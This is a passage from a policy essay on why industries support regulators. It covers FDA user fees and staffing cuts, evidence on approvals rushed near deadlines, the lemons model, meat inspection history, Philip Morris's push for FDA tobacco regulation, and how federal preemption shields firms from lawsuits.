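On April 1, 2025, the administration began laying off about 3,500 FDA employees, part of a plan by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to cut 10,000 jobs across his department. The layoffs spared reviewers but hit many of the policy, legal and administrative staff who support them. Gaffney's sources at the agency estimated that about half of its fee-negotiating team had been dismissed or had left voluntarily. A hiring freeze kept managers from replacing people who left.

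Later that month, dozens of biotech executives and investors wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate health committee. BioPharma Dive reports that the group had already issued two letters, one defending science and one warning about FDA budget cuts. The lead signer was Peter Kolchinsky of the investment firm RA Capital Management, who founded the advocacy group No Patient Left Behind.

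*A Letter to Senate HELP Committee Chairman Bill Cassidy* asked him to find out where the FDA had lost capacity, help restore it, and protect the agency's ability to collect fees. It also urged the FDA to lift the hiring freeze for critical jobs. In one example from the letter, the FDA suspended a Massachusetts company's dispute resolution process because the company's contact at the agency wasn't confident that any senior staff would be left to review the case. In another, a California company turned to the European Medicines Agency earlier than planned to enroll patients abroad and stay on schedule.

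Some of the signers also named eight FDA employees they wanted back, most of whom ran the fee program or planned its staffing. Companies benefit when the officials they bargain with are competent, though asking for those officials back could also look like asking for friends. Gaffney notes that a deal both parties accept but the agency can't carry out is a serious risk for the companies, and that negotiators need years to learn how the FDA works. FDA minutes from November 4, 2025 list names matching four of the eight among the agency's representatives. The letter may have had nothing to do with their apparent return, since Kennedy had already admitted that about 20% of the dismissals would need to be reversed.

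In November, No Patient Left Behind wrote again. *A Letter to FDA Commissioner Marty Makary* (2025) includes a survey of chief executives and regulatory staff, 82% of whom said they were worried about the FDA's ability to function. The group gives no sample size or response rate, and worried executives were probably more likely to answer, so the figure can't be taken to represent the whole industry. The comments are more useful. Executives described missed deadlines, canceled meetings and reviewers who reversed what earlier reviewers had agreed. They asked Makary to recruit and keep experienced specialists, and to make sure the FDA's decisions didn't depend on who was in charge. They also faulted the agency for not defending established vaccine science, a complaint that has more to do with public trust than with speed.

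A health department spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that what companies saw as shifting expectations was often the natural result of new data (*In letter to Makary, biotech CEOs push for FDA stability*). That may be right in some cases. One executive complained that the FDA had asked for more conservative statistics and therefore a larger study. The request could have been an inexperienced reviewer's whim or a good reviewer doing the job properly, and we can't tell which from an anonymous quotation.

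The signers wanted discretion as well as rigor. In April they had praised senior officials whose judgment let reviewers set aside formal guidance that would "stymie progress" if applied strictly. An experienced reviewer is more likely to know when an unusual trial is good enough. The same discretion can help a weak application, and a company will tend to value it in either case.

### Why small firms wrote and large ones bargained

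None of the signers named by BioPharma Dive and Fierce Biotech ran one of the largest drug companies. The letters came mostly from small biotech firms and their investors, and described those firms' problems. A company with one experimental drug and no sales depends on investors' money. If the FDA cancels a meeting and a trial starts six months late, the company still has to pay its scientists for those months, and it may have to raise more money before it has results. A large company can wait on one product while it sells fifty others. Large companies also have trade groups and their own staff in the fee negotiations, and they may have been reluctant to criticize the administration in public.

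The two groups also pay very different fees. A company with no approved product pays no annual product fee. A small business can get its first application fee waived, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. In fiscal 2025, about 43% of applications, counted as full-fee equivalents, incurred no fee. The firms that wrote the letters were therefore asking for reviewers who would be funded mostly by larger companies.

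This probably helps explain a contradiction in what the industry wanted that November. At a meeting on November 4, the trade groups' negotiators supported the fee program as a whole but proposed limiting new positions, capping the inflation adjustment and dropping the adjustment that raises fees when the workload grows. Earlier in that meeting, the FDA had pointed out that by many measures its workload had grown faster than its staff over the last three agreements. On November 20, the biotech executives pleaded with Makary to hire and keep experts.

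The negotiators had some reason to doubt that more money would bring more reviewers, since industry fees can't override a hiring freeze. The FDA's account for fiscal 2025 shows that the drug center had filled one of the four reviewer jobs that the workload adjustment was supposed to fund, and the biologics center had filled none. Unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million, mostly because the agency spent less than planned on things other than pay. Total staff time on drug review increased slightly, to 5,153 full-time equivalents, but that figure includes approved leave, so it may mask some of the loss of staff.

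### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee authority expires on September 30, 2027. If Congress lets it lapse, the FDA can't collect new fees, though it can spend what it has saved. BIO recalls that in past cycles the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the deadline approached. Some reviewers might well leave before Congress acted.

The FDA and the drug industry had finished negotiating by May 2026, after 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. The FDA published the proposed commitment letter for 2028 to 2032 that August. MichBio's *PDUFA VIII*, a summary by BIO's Michigan affiliate, confirms that the letter keeps the existing review timelines. Most of the new promises concern avoidable refusals. Problems at the factory, for example, often hold up a drug whose clinical results are good. Under the new terms, the company could meet the FDA about its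 factories three to six months before applying and again after an inspection. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) adds that the agency could then extend its target date once, by three months, to give the company time to fix the problem. It is unusual for a fee agreement to allow a slower decision, but companies would rather wait longer for approval than be refused on schedule.

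Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, a column for the trade publication Capsul News, calls this the first fee deal in thirty years to get shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring. On that point the trade groups seem to have got much of what they asked for. They also got a proposed penalty replaced with a discount. The administration had wanted to charge companies $10 million if they ran their first human trials overseas, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The proposal now halves the application fee, a saving of about $2 million, for companies that run an early trial in the United States.

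The industry partly lost a dispute over application fees. Some companies had avoided the fee by first seeking approval of a drug for a rare disease and later adding a common one. The FDA called this a loophole and wanted them to pay the fee at the second step. According to FDA minutes from December 11, 2025, industry opposed the change, arguing that it would discourage work on rare diseases. Under the August proposal, companies would pay half the fee at that step.

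Both trade groups back the agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), sent in October, urges Congress to renew the program without delay. The FDA has until January 15, 2027, to send Congress the final version. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and Hobbs expects them to defend normal FDA procedure more firmly but also to worry the industry with bills on drug prices. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* doesn't think the elections will affect the renewal.

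### Did the fees make reviews faster?

Reviews became much faster after 1992. KFF Health News gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The Chamber of Commerce puts the current median at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, almost exactly the targets plus the 60-day check. The FDA's drug review staff also grew, by BIO's count, from 1,277 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 2,365 in 2002.

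It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the fees, because we can't observe how the FDA would have performed without them and other policies changed in the same years. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, a study of all new drugs approved from 1980 to 2022, found that more than half had used at least one special designation or expedited pathway. The average number of priority approvals more than doubled after 1992. When more drugs get the shorter target, the average review time falls even if the FDA reviews each kind of drug no faster. Still, it would be surprising if nearly doubling the staff had made little difference.

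The fees also came with deadlines, so the before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of having more reviewers from the effect of hurrying them. This is the more important question for drug safety.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who later co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, published a study of the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they examined all the "new molecular entities" (drugs with active ingredients the FDA had not approved before) that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They looked at how the timing of approvals changed once there were deadlines, and at what happened to the drugs afterwards.

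Approvals had begun to bunch up just before the deadline, and the drugs approved then had more problems later. Carpenter told Outsourcing-Pharma (*FDA deadlines compromise drug safety*, 2008) that these drugs were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns, two to seven times more likely to receive an added "black box" label (the FDA's most prominent warning), and twice as likely to undergo manufacturing changes. The study compared them with drugs approved at other times, including some approved well before their deadlines, so it suggests that rushing to meet a deadline is dangerous but doesn't show that fast reviews are dangerous in general.

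The FDA rejected the finding. The Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal that summer. Such disputes matter because few drugs are ever withdrawn, so correcting a single approval date could change the result substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies withdraw 4 of 80 drugs approved near the deadline and 4 of 240 others, making the first group's rate three times as high. If one withdrawn drug turns out to belong in the second group, the ratio drops to about 1.8. Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the question in 2012, in the *American Journal of Political Science*, and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

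The deadlines may not be the cause. Drugs with ambiguous safety results take longer to review, so they are more likely to still be under review at the deadline, and some of them would have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. The decades of data from before 1992 help because they show how drugs fared after long reviews with no deadline, but the drugs and standards of the 1960s were also different.

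On balance, the evidence supports moderate concern about last-minute approvals, though the size of the effect is quite uncertain. It doesn't support the claim that user fees themselves made drugs unsafe. The researchers quoted in Psychiatric Times thought the agency could stay efficient by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". Fees can pay for staff whether the agency relies more or less on deadlines.

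### Whom the reviewers serve

Critics have warned since 1992 that an agency dependent on drug companies for money will come to treat them as its customers. These critics now include groups as different as Public Citizen, which wants fees reduced to "as close to zero as possible", and allies of Kennedy, the health secretary behind the layoffs, who cite the fees as evidence that the industry has corrupted the FDA.

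The usual reply is that the deadlines affect only the timing of the FDA's decisions. BIO says the fees change no safety standard. The way the FDA handles the money partly supports this. It pools the fees, hires its own staff and assigns them to general areas of work rather than to particular applications. A drug's failure doesn't entitle the company to a refund of its application fee, and the agency doesn't earn a bonus for approving a drug. So a single company has little financial hold over the reviewer who reads its application.

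The reply is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the fee system can favor it even if no decision on any drug is biased. Every five years the industry's representatives negotiate what most of the drug-review budget will pay for. By law, the FDA may not spend these fees on reviewing advertisements once a drug is on sale, or on most inspections unrelated to an application. Until the third agreement began in fiscal 2003, it also couldn't spend them on monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026, total user fees rose by about 32% and appropriations by about 4%, so money for the work that companies will pay for has grown faster than money for the work that depends on Congress.

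A deadline can also influence a reviewer's decision even though it doesn't require a particular one. A reviewer with one open question and two weeks left can approve the drug, refuse it or miss the target. Refusing means a dispute with the company and perhaps with patients who are waiting, while missing the target shows up in the agency's performance figures. Approval may be the easiest option, which would fit the bunching that Carpenter and his colleagues found.

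Public Citizen's proposal to replace the fees with taxpayer money is a test of what drug companies value. If taxpayers paid for the same number of reviewers, the industry would save well over a billion dollars a year and still have a well-staffed regulator. But it would lose the chance to negotiate for target dates, meetings and early warnings of trouble in return for its money. Although the trade groups have fought to keep the public share of funding from shrinking, they want Congress to renew the fees rather than replace them.

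## Public trust that firms cannot create on their own

FDA approval helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug from a company they have never heard of. The company can publish its own claims about safety, but so can a company whose drug doesn't work. If buyers can't tell the two companies apart, the honest one may want an outsider to do it for them.

### The market for lemons

The standard explanation comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars. The owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon" in American slang) and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

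Suppose half the products in a market are worth 100 to buyers and cost 80 to make, while the other half are worth 20 and cost 10. Buyers who can't distinguish them will pay no more than the average:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

Good sellers leave the market when the price is 60, because a good product costs 80 to make. Buyers notice that only bad products remain, and the price drops to 20. If a good seller can get a reliable certificate for 5, it spends 85, sells for 100 and keeps 15, so it comes back.

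An imperfect certificate can still work if the inspector rejects most bad products. If the inspector passes every good product and a share *f* of the bad ones, a certified product is worth on average (100 + 20*f*) ÷ (1 + *f*). Good sellers need at least 85, so *f* can't exceed about 23%. If the inspector passes everything, the price returns to 60 and the certificate adds an expense without raising the price.

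In Akerlof's own, more extreme example, buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should sell. But at any price, only owners who value their cars at less than that price will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero upward, the average car on offer is worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

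Akerlof also explains why a seller can't easily solve the problem by making better products. When buyers judge by the average, a company that improves its product pays the full cost, but most of the reward goes to the whole group of sellers through a slightly better shared reputation.

### Why the power to refuse matters

Unlike sellers in the lemons example, the maker of a new drug often doesn't know how good its product is and has to pay for tests to find out. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model a firm and a regulator that are both unsure of a product's quality. The firm can pay for up to two tests before applying for approval, and everyone can see the results. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's.

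As an invented example, suppose a firm's experience so far amounts to 3 successes in 10 trials, an expected quality of 0.30, and the regulator requires 0.32. Without a regulator, the firm would start selling immediately, because the product is already worth selling and tests cost money. With a regulator, it has to run a test first. One success raises the estimate to 4 in 11, or about 0.36, which is enough. A weaker product that starts at 2 in 10 needs two successes to reach 4 in 12, or about 0.33. The regulator can't see where a firm started, so it may refuse some products with only one test success, which gives the weaker firm a reason to keep testing.

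These extra tests help buyers too. In the second half of the model, consumers learn about products by using them, and they switch to better ones sooner when approval has already reduced their uncertainty. This happens even if they don't mind risk and even if approval barely improves average quality. But the benefit depends on the regulator's veto, because if the agency could only invite the firm to send in test results, the firm would have no reason to run the tests.

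The model leaves out many of the costs of regulation, and it assumes that test results reach consumers, which Carpenter and colleagues admit often doesn't happen in medicine. They also warn that the gain in confidence disappears if people think the firm is fooling the regulator or colluding with it. As evidence, they cite a 2003 study by the economist Marc Law, which found that Americans ate more of the foods that state laws regulated. Most of those laws didn't require approval before sale, though, so the study supports the general idea better than it supports the model.

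A firm that wants public trust should therefore want an overseer that can refuse approval, even to the firm itself. The aviation businesses that sought federal inspection in the 1920s, when many people feared flying, may have reasoned this way. The argument applies best to companies that are confident in their products, because a company with a weak product would prefer to be certified without being tested.

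### Meat inspection and the export bans

American meatpackers had a lemons problem in the 1880s. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882 (Newman 2024, *Playing the Defense*). Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, regards the bans largely as protectionism but concedes that the packers did sell infected pork.

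The large Chicago packers, led by Armour, Swift and Morris, at first hesitated to support federal inspection because it might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they saw they could present it as extra quality control. An Armour representative later said the company knew its meat was good, but that inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government". In 1884 a lobbyist for the packers proposed voluntary inspection of exports, paid for by the packers.

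The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 made inspection compulsory for exports and available for meat sold across state lines, at the taxpayer's expense. According to Newman, the government's seal let the Chicago packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product. Several countries lifted their bans, and meat exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Inspection was not the only cause of this eleven-year recovery, but no private brand could have satisfied a foreign government that demanded an official certificate.

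The packers also had troubles at home. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the 1891 act to the antitrust law passed the year before. Local slaughterhouses were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers feared the packers' power as buyers of livestock. Both groups had reason to spread stories of diseased meat. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* quotes Libecap's conclusion that there was "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time. If he is right, the packers needed a certificate partly to answer false accusations. The lemons model applies whether or not buyers' fears are justified, because the good seller loses the sale either way.

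The packers disliked having animals condemned, because they bore the loss of each carcass while small competitors without federal inspection did not. According to Newman, the Chicago packers secretly sold some of the condemned meat to Americans, and in 1895 Congress set penalties for selling it across state lines. The packers believed, with some scientific support, that thorough cooking made much of this meat safe. But they were using the government's guarantee to sell approved meat while evading its decisions to condemn other meat. The dispute also shows that inspection was more than a formality, since the packers would have had nothing to evade if inspectors had passed every animal.

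### Who should pay for the seal

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filth and diseased animals in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Meat sales fell. That spring, Senator Albert Beveridge proposed stricter inspection, under which the Agriculture Department would set sanitary rules and the packers would pay for the inspectors.

The packers wanted to keep federal inspection but fought having to pay for it. J. Ogden Armour, who then ran the family company, wrote that inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy" on their products. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them." The packers' allies in the House drafted a replacement bill that left the cost with taxpayers, and the Senate conceded in June. Sinclair later complained, in a passage quoted by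 Econlib (2010), that the public paid for federal inspection "for the benefit of the packers."

Gabriel Kolko, the historian who argued that railroads had wanted regulation, described the large packers as strong supporters of meat inspection too. Newman shares his suspicion of the law but argues that reformers and politicians started the campaign for the 1906 act, and that the packers supported it only after they had changed it. Newman's account seems better, and it resembles other historians' objection to Kolko's account of the railroads.

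The packers could have valued the seal and still objected to paying for it. They had offered to pay for a version of it in 1884, but by 1906 they had received free inspection for fifteen years, and Beveridge was proposing to end the subsidy. They could reasonably hope that Congress would keep paying, whereas drug companies later agreed to pay for reviewers because they couldn't get faster decisions any other way.

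Paying inspectors with public money may also have made the seal more convincing, since inspectors paid by the packers would have looked less independent. But many people expected little even from federal inspectors. *In Roosevelt's Name We Bust Trusts* (Junod, 2005) describes a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Puck* that shows tiny inspectors closely examining one another while the Beef Trust, as critics called the big packers, hides bribes behind its back.

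### Philip Morris asks for the FDA

The packers were talking to Congress and newspapers. The best evidence of what a company says in private comes from Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, whose internal papers became public after a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states. McDaniel and Malone analyzed about 3,000 of them in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005).

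In 1996 the FDA claimed the authority to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Shortly after winning, Philip Morris began saying publicly that it wanted some form of regulation, a change it had been discussing since October 1998. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, another study of the company's papers, attributes its change of tactics in those years to unprecedented legal losses and plummeting public opinion.

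Steve Parrish, Philip Morris's senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan to get people to see the company as a normal, legitimate corporation. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) defines corporate legitimacy as the public's general perception that a company follows shared norms. In a poll for Philip Morris that month, 50% of adults had an unfavorable image of the company, but the figure fell to 35% when people knew that it supported FDA regulation. This is a large change for one piece of information, though reactions during a poll may not last.

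In public the company talked more about predictability. It had tested explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones, and it then included "stability, predictability and uniformity" among the core messages in an internal memo. Predictability was therefore partly a sales pitch, but the company also privately wanted the rules settled, because it thought regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one. Olney had given the railroads much the same advice about a hostile Congress.

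The documents that McDaniel and Malone quote contain less about harming competitors. Other tobacco companies opposed the bills, and a Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that their opposition would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco". Critics later nicknamed the legislation the Marlboro Monopoly Act, arguing that limits on advertising would protect the brand smokers already knew. Philip Morris may well have seen that competitive advantage, but its concern for its image is much better documented.

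### A regulator that could not ban cigarettes

Philip Morris sought a less strict regulator than the trust motive predicts. In a confidential 1998 paper, described by Landman on the advocacy site PR Watch, company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation but called the FDA's usual "safe and effective" test "troubling". No cigarette could pass it, so the agency might have to ban them all. He wanted the government to ensure that manufacturers added no extra danger and that smokers knew the risks.

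Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. The law was much tougher than the one the company had sought eight years earlier.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes or removing all nicotine | No such power for the FDA | Reserved to Congress |
| Changes to ingredients | None that would make cigarettes unappealing | FDA may order changes to protect public health, with no exception for taste |
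| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures and text on half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar words | Allowed | Prohibited without FDA permission |
| Reduced-risk products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |

Philip Morris supported the law anyway. McDaniel and Malone suspected that when the company backed a similar bill in 2004, it knew the bill would fail. That explanation is less convincing for its support in 2009, when Democrats controlled Congress and the bill was likely to pass. The company had won its most important limit, protection against a ban, and may have feared that the next bill would be worse.

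The lemons model fits this case poorly. A certificate helps when some products are good and buyers can't tell which, but every cigarette is dangerous, and smokers had been reading warnings since the 1960s. Philip Morris wanted people to trust the company itself. It could gain some of that trust just by announcing its support for FDA regulation, and the 2001 poll showed such a gain eight years before the FDA had any authority over its products.

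The company also said that FDA regulation would give smokers more information about ingredients. Yet *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the company worked through trade associations and other businesses to oppose ingredient-disclosure rules in Massachusetts.

### Why health groups disagreed

The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids opposed one of the weaker bills in 2001. They objected that a company could challenge almost any effective change to cigarettes by claiming it spoiled the taste. By 2004 they were supporting a stronger bill alongside Philip Morris. These groups cared more about the FDA's new powers over ingredients and marketing than about the company's reasons for accepting them.

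Other tobacco opponents thought FDA regulation wasn't worth the risk that the agency's name would make cigarettes seem safer. In Philip Morris's own poll, 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Ruth Malone, quoted in UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), urged caution about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company". The tobacco-control blog Tobacco Analysis, in *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005), took the study as evidence that the company would be the winner.

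*Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* warns that people could easily assume "FDA regulation" of cigarettes meant the extensive power the agency has over medicines, although the 2004 bill offered weaker powers. Philip Morris would then benefit from the reputation the FDA had earned by rejecting drugs.

Some critics also suspected that the company wanted the quarrel itself. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* cites Project Sunrise, a 1996 planning exercise that recommended dividing the company's opponents. This doesn't mean the health groups were duped, since they had rejected the bill with the taste exception and the law they eventually got had none.

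### Buying trust without a government

Firms can also reduce buyers' doubts without a regulator. Akerlof lists guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the company. Private laboratories can also certify products. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods since the 1890s and can withhold its mark from those that fail.

In some markets, it may be enough for someone to verify what sellers disclose. Lecture notes from MIT contrast the lemons problem with the "full disclosure principle". If the best seller can prove its quality, it will, and buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent. This gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose too, and so on down. According to the economist David Autor, quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, which case applies depends on whether a credible way to disclose exists and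 what disclosure costs. A standards body that checks claims could provide that way to disclose without the power to forbid sales.

The Chicago packers first tried to win trust on their own. They advertised brands such as Armour Star and Swift Premium, and by 1900 half a million tourists a year were visiting the stockyards. Sales still fell after *The Jungle* because readers had come to doubt the whole industry, including its tours. Chemical companies have a similar problem when an explosion at one plant damages the reputation of all of them. Private certifiers also depend on sellers who can switch to a more lenient certifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Industry puts pressure on public overseers too, but a packer couldn't replace a federal inspector it disliked.

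### Telling real scrutiny from the appearance of it

The number of refusals can be a misleading measure of how strict an overseer is. An overseer may refuse few products because it is lax, or because firms with bad products don't apply. Withdrawn applications and changes made during review would help to show which. In the meat case, condemned carcasses are good evidence because the packers lost money on them.

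A better test is to buy approved products at random and have an independent laboratory examine them. In the earlier example, the certificate stops working once the inspector passes more than about 23% of the bad products. Real markets have no such exact threshold, but a high failure rate among approved goods would show that buyers were trusting only the overseer's name. Researchers could also check how buyers respond when the overseer clears one company's product and refuses another's. If sales respond only to a company's announcement that it welcomes regulation, the overseer's work adds little.

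In December 2018 Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris's American cigarette business, bought 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul for $12.8 billion. In June 2022 the FDA used the 2009 law to order Juul's products off the market. Juul went to court, and the agency suspended the order within weeks and authorized the products in 2025. The agency could evidently threaten a large investment by a company that had lobbied for its authority. But the same law let cigarettes already on sale in early 2007, including Marlboro, stay on the market without the review that Juul's products faced.

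## Protection from lawsuits and from conflicting state rules

The 2009 tobacco law gave Philip Morris a federal regulator but no new protection in court, because Congress expressly preserved state product liability law. Companies in some other industries have gained more protection, and they may value a federal overseer partly because it shields them from state legislation and injured customers' lawsuits.

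### How an agency can protect a company in court

Congress sometimes states in a statute that federal law preempts state law. Where it doesn't, a court can still infer preemption if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or if federal law covers the subject so fully that it leaves the states no room to add their own rules.

The simplest use of preemption is to block state rules. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, and if it gets one, other states can copy its standards. A carmaker therefore designs for one or two sets of standards instead of fifty. Some AI developers have asked Congress to preempt state AI laws.

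Preemption can also block suits by injured people, even though a jury's award of damages isn't a regulation. A jury that finds a design negligent has in effect decided that the company had a duty to design the product differently. Courts often treat that duty as a state requirement, which a federal statute can override.

A company that can't get a lawsuit dismissed may still use its compliance with federal rules as evidence that it took due care. In most states the jury can consider this evidence and still find against the company. Some legislatures have given compliance more weight. New Jersey presumes that an FDA-approved warning was adequate unless the patient proves otherwise. A Michigan law that took effect in 1996 made drug companies immune from most suits over FDA-approved drugs, until the legislature repealed it in 2023.

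Displacement applies to law made by federal judges. For a long time, they let a state sue an out-of-state polluter for public nuisance, which means interfering with something the whole public shares, such as clean air. Congress can close off such claims just by legislating on the subject. *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* (Engels, Kranz and Mergen, 2025) explains that to block a state-law claim, a company must show that Congress intended to preempt it, but displacement requires no such proof.

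### Approved devices and approved drugs

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while his doctor was inflating it. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review for medical devices. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this statute blocked the suit. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's requirements.

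The ruling protects only a small share of devices. Most reach the market through a quicker review, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court had decided in 1996 that this clearance generally doesn't block lawsuits. FDA staff spent about 1,200 hours on an average premarket approval and about 20 on the quicker review. According to the *Riegel* opinion, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the quicker review in 2005 and gave premarket approval to 32, or about 1% of the total. Protection from lawsuits therefore gives a heart valve maker a reason to defend the FDA's strictest review, but gives a maker of simple surgical tools hardly any.

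Drug makers got a different result a year later. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm in 2000 after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan reached an artery and caused gangrene. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not rule out the method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for Levine, 6–3. FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning first and get the agency's approval afterwards. Congress had also never enacted an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, as it had for devices. To defeat such a claim, a drug company needs clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning.

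Makers of generic drugs fared better in 2011, when the Court decided that patients could not sue them for inadequate warnings. A generic drug must carry the same label as the original, so its maker cannot add a warning. After the ruling, a patient's right to sue could depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the original or a generic.

Protection from lawsuits can't be the main reason that makers of new drugs defend the FDA. If it were, their support should have weakened after they lost in *Wyeth* in 2009. Nothing suggests that it did, and in 2012 they agreed to pay user fees for another five years. FDA approval still helps them at trial, but that is a small benefit for more than a billion dollars a year in fees.

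### How the EPA's authority blocked climate suits

The liability motive is much stronger among electric utilities. In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large power producers. The plaintiffs claimed that the companies' carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance and asked the courts to cap those emissions and lower the cap every year.

While the case was under way, environmentalists won another, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA concluded in its "endangerment finding" that these gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding gave the agency its legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

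The environmentalists' victory then helped the utilities. If the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, Congress had already assigned the problem to the EPA. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Court held without dissent that the Act displaced the federal nuisance claims and left "no room for a parallel track" (quoted in Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026, *Eliminating the Foundation*). The Court added that the EPA didn't need to have issued any limits. Because Congress had given the agency the decision, federal judges could not step in even if the EPA decided against regulating power plants.

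The justices did not decide whether states could bring similar claims under their own law. Even so, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the ruling has effectively protected large emitters from federal nuisance claims for 15 years. It also gave utilities an unusual incentive to favor an EPA that has authority over carbon dioxide but uses it sparingly, because the authority protects them in court and its sparing use keeps their costs low. Olney's advice to the railroads about a supervisor with nominal powers would also apply to these utilities.

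### What industry said when the EPA proposed to withdraw

In June 2025 the EPA proposed ending carbon limits on power plants, and on August 1 it proposed repealing the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Chemnick (2025), in *Industry shows tension over EPA plan to kill climate rule*, reports that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, urged the agency to issue "a final rule that will survive legal scrutiny" and did not ask for a complete withdrawal. The EPA preferred a legal argument meant to stop any later administration from limiting the plants' emissions. The utilities favored the agency's alternative, a modest rule that would keep some existing standards.

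They had taken this position for years. *Will Endangerment Finding Repeal Trigger New State Actions on Climate?*, a news article reposted on e-mc2.gr, describes the institute as a consistent supporter of EPA authority over greenhouse gases and quotes its fear of "a patchwork" of state rules without that authority.

A company might want to keep a rule it dislikes if the rule helps protect it from lawsuits. Suppose that a modest carbon rule costs a utility $50 million a year and that losing a nuisance suit would cost it $5 billion. Repealing the rule would cost the utility more than it saves, on average, if repeal raised the yearly chance of losing such a suit by more than one percentage point. The utilities also had another motive. A power plant runs for decades, and the institute told the EPA that it wanted long-term certainty for investment. A weak rule that survives in court provides more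 certainty than a repeal that the next president might reverse.

In January 2026 Mike Sommers, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, told reporters that his oil industry group supported repealing the finding for vehicles but "would not support" repealing it for stationary sources such as power plants and industrial sites (Volcovici (2026), in *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles*). He said that the EPA clearly had authority over stationary sources and that the industry supported federal regulation of methane.

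The split closely fits the companies' interests. Car standards reduce gasoline sales, so oil companies gain if the standards are eliminated. The companies also have less to fear from the states on vehicles, because the Clean Air Act forbids most state standards for new cars but lets states regulate power plants and factories more strictly than the EPA does. Sommers may well believe the methane argument, but it does not explain why the EPA should have authority over refineries and not trucks.

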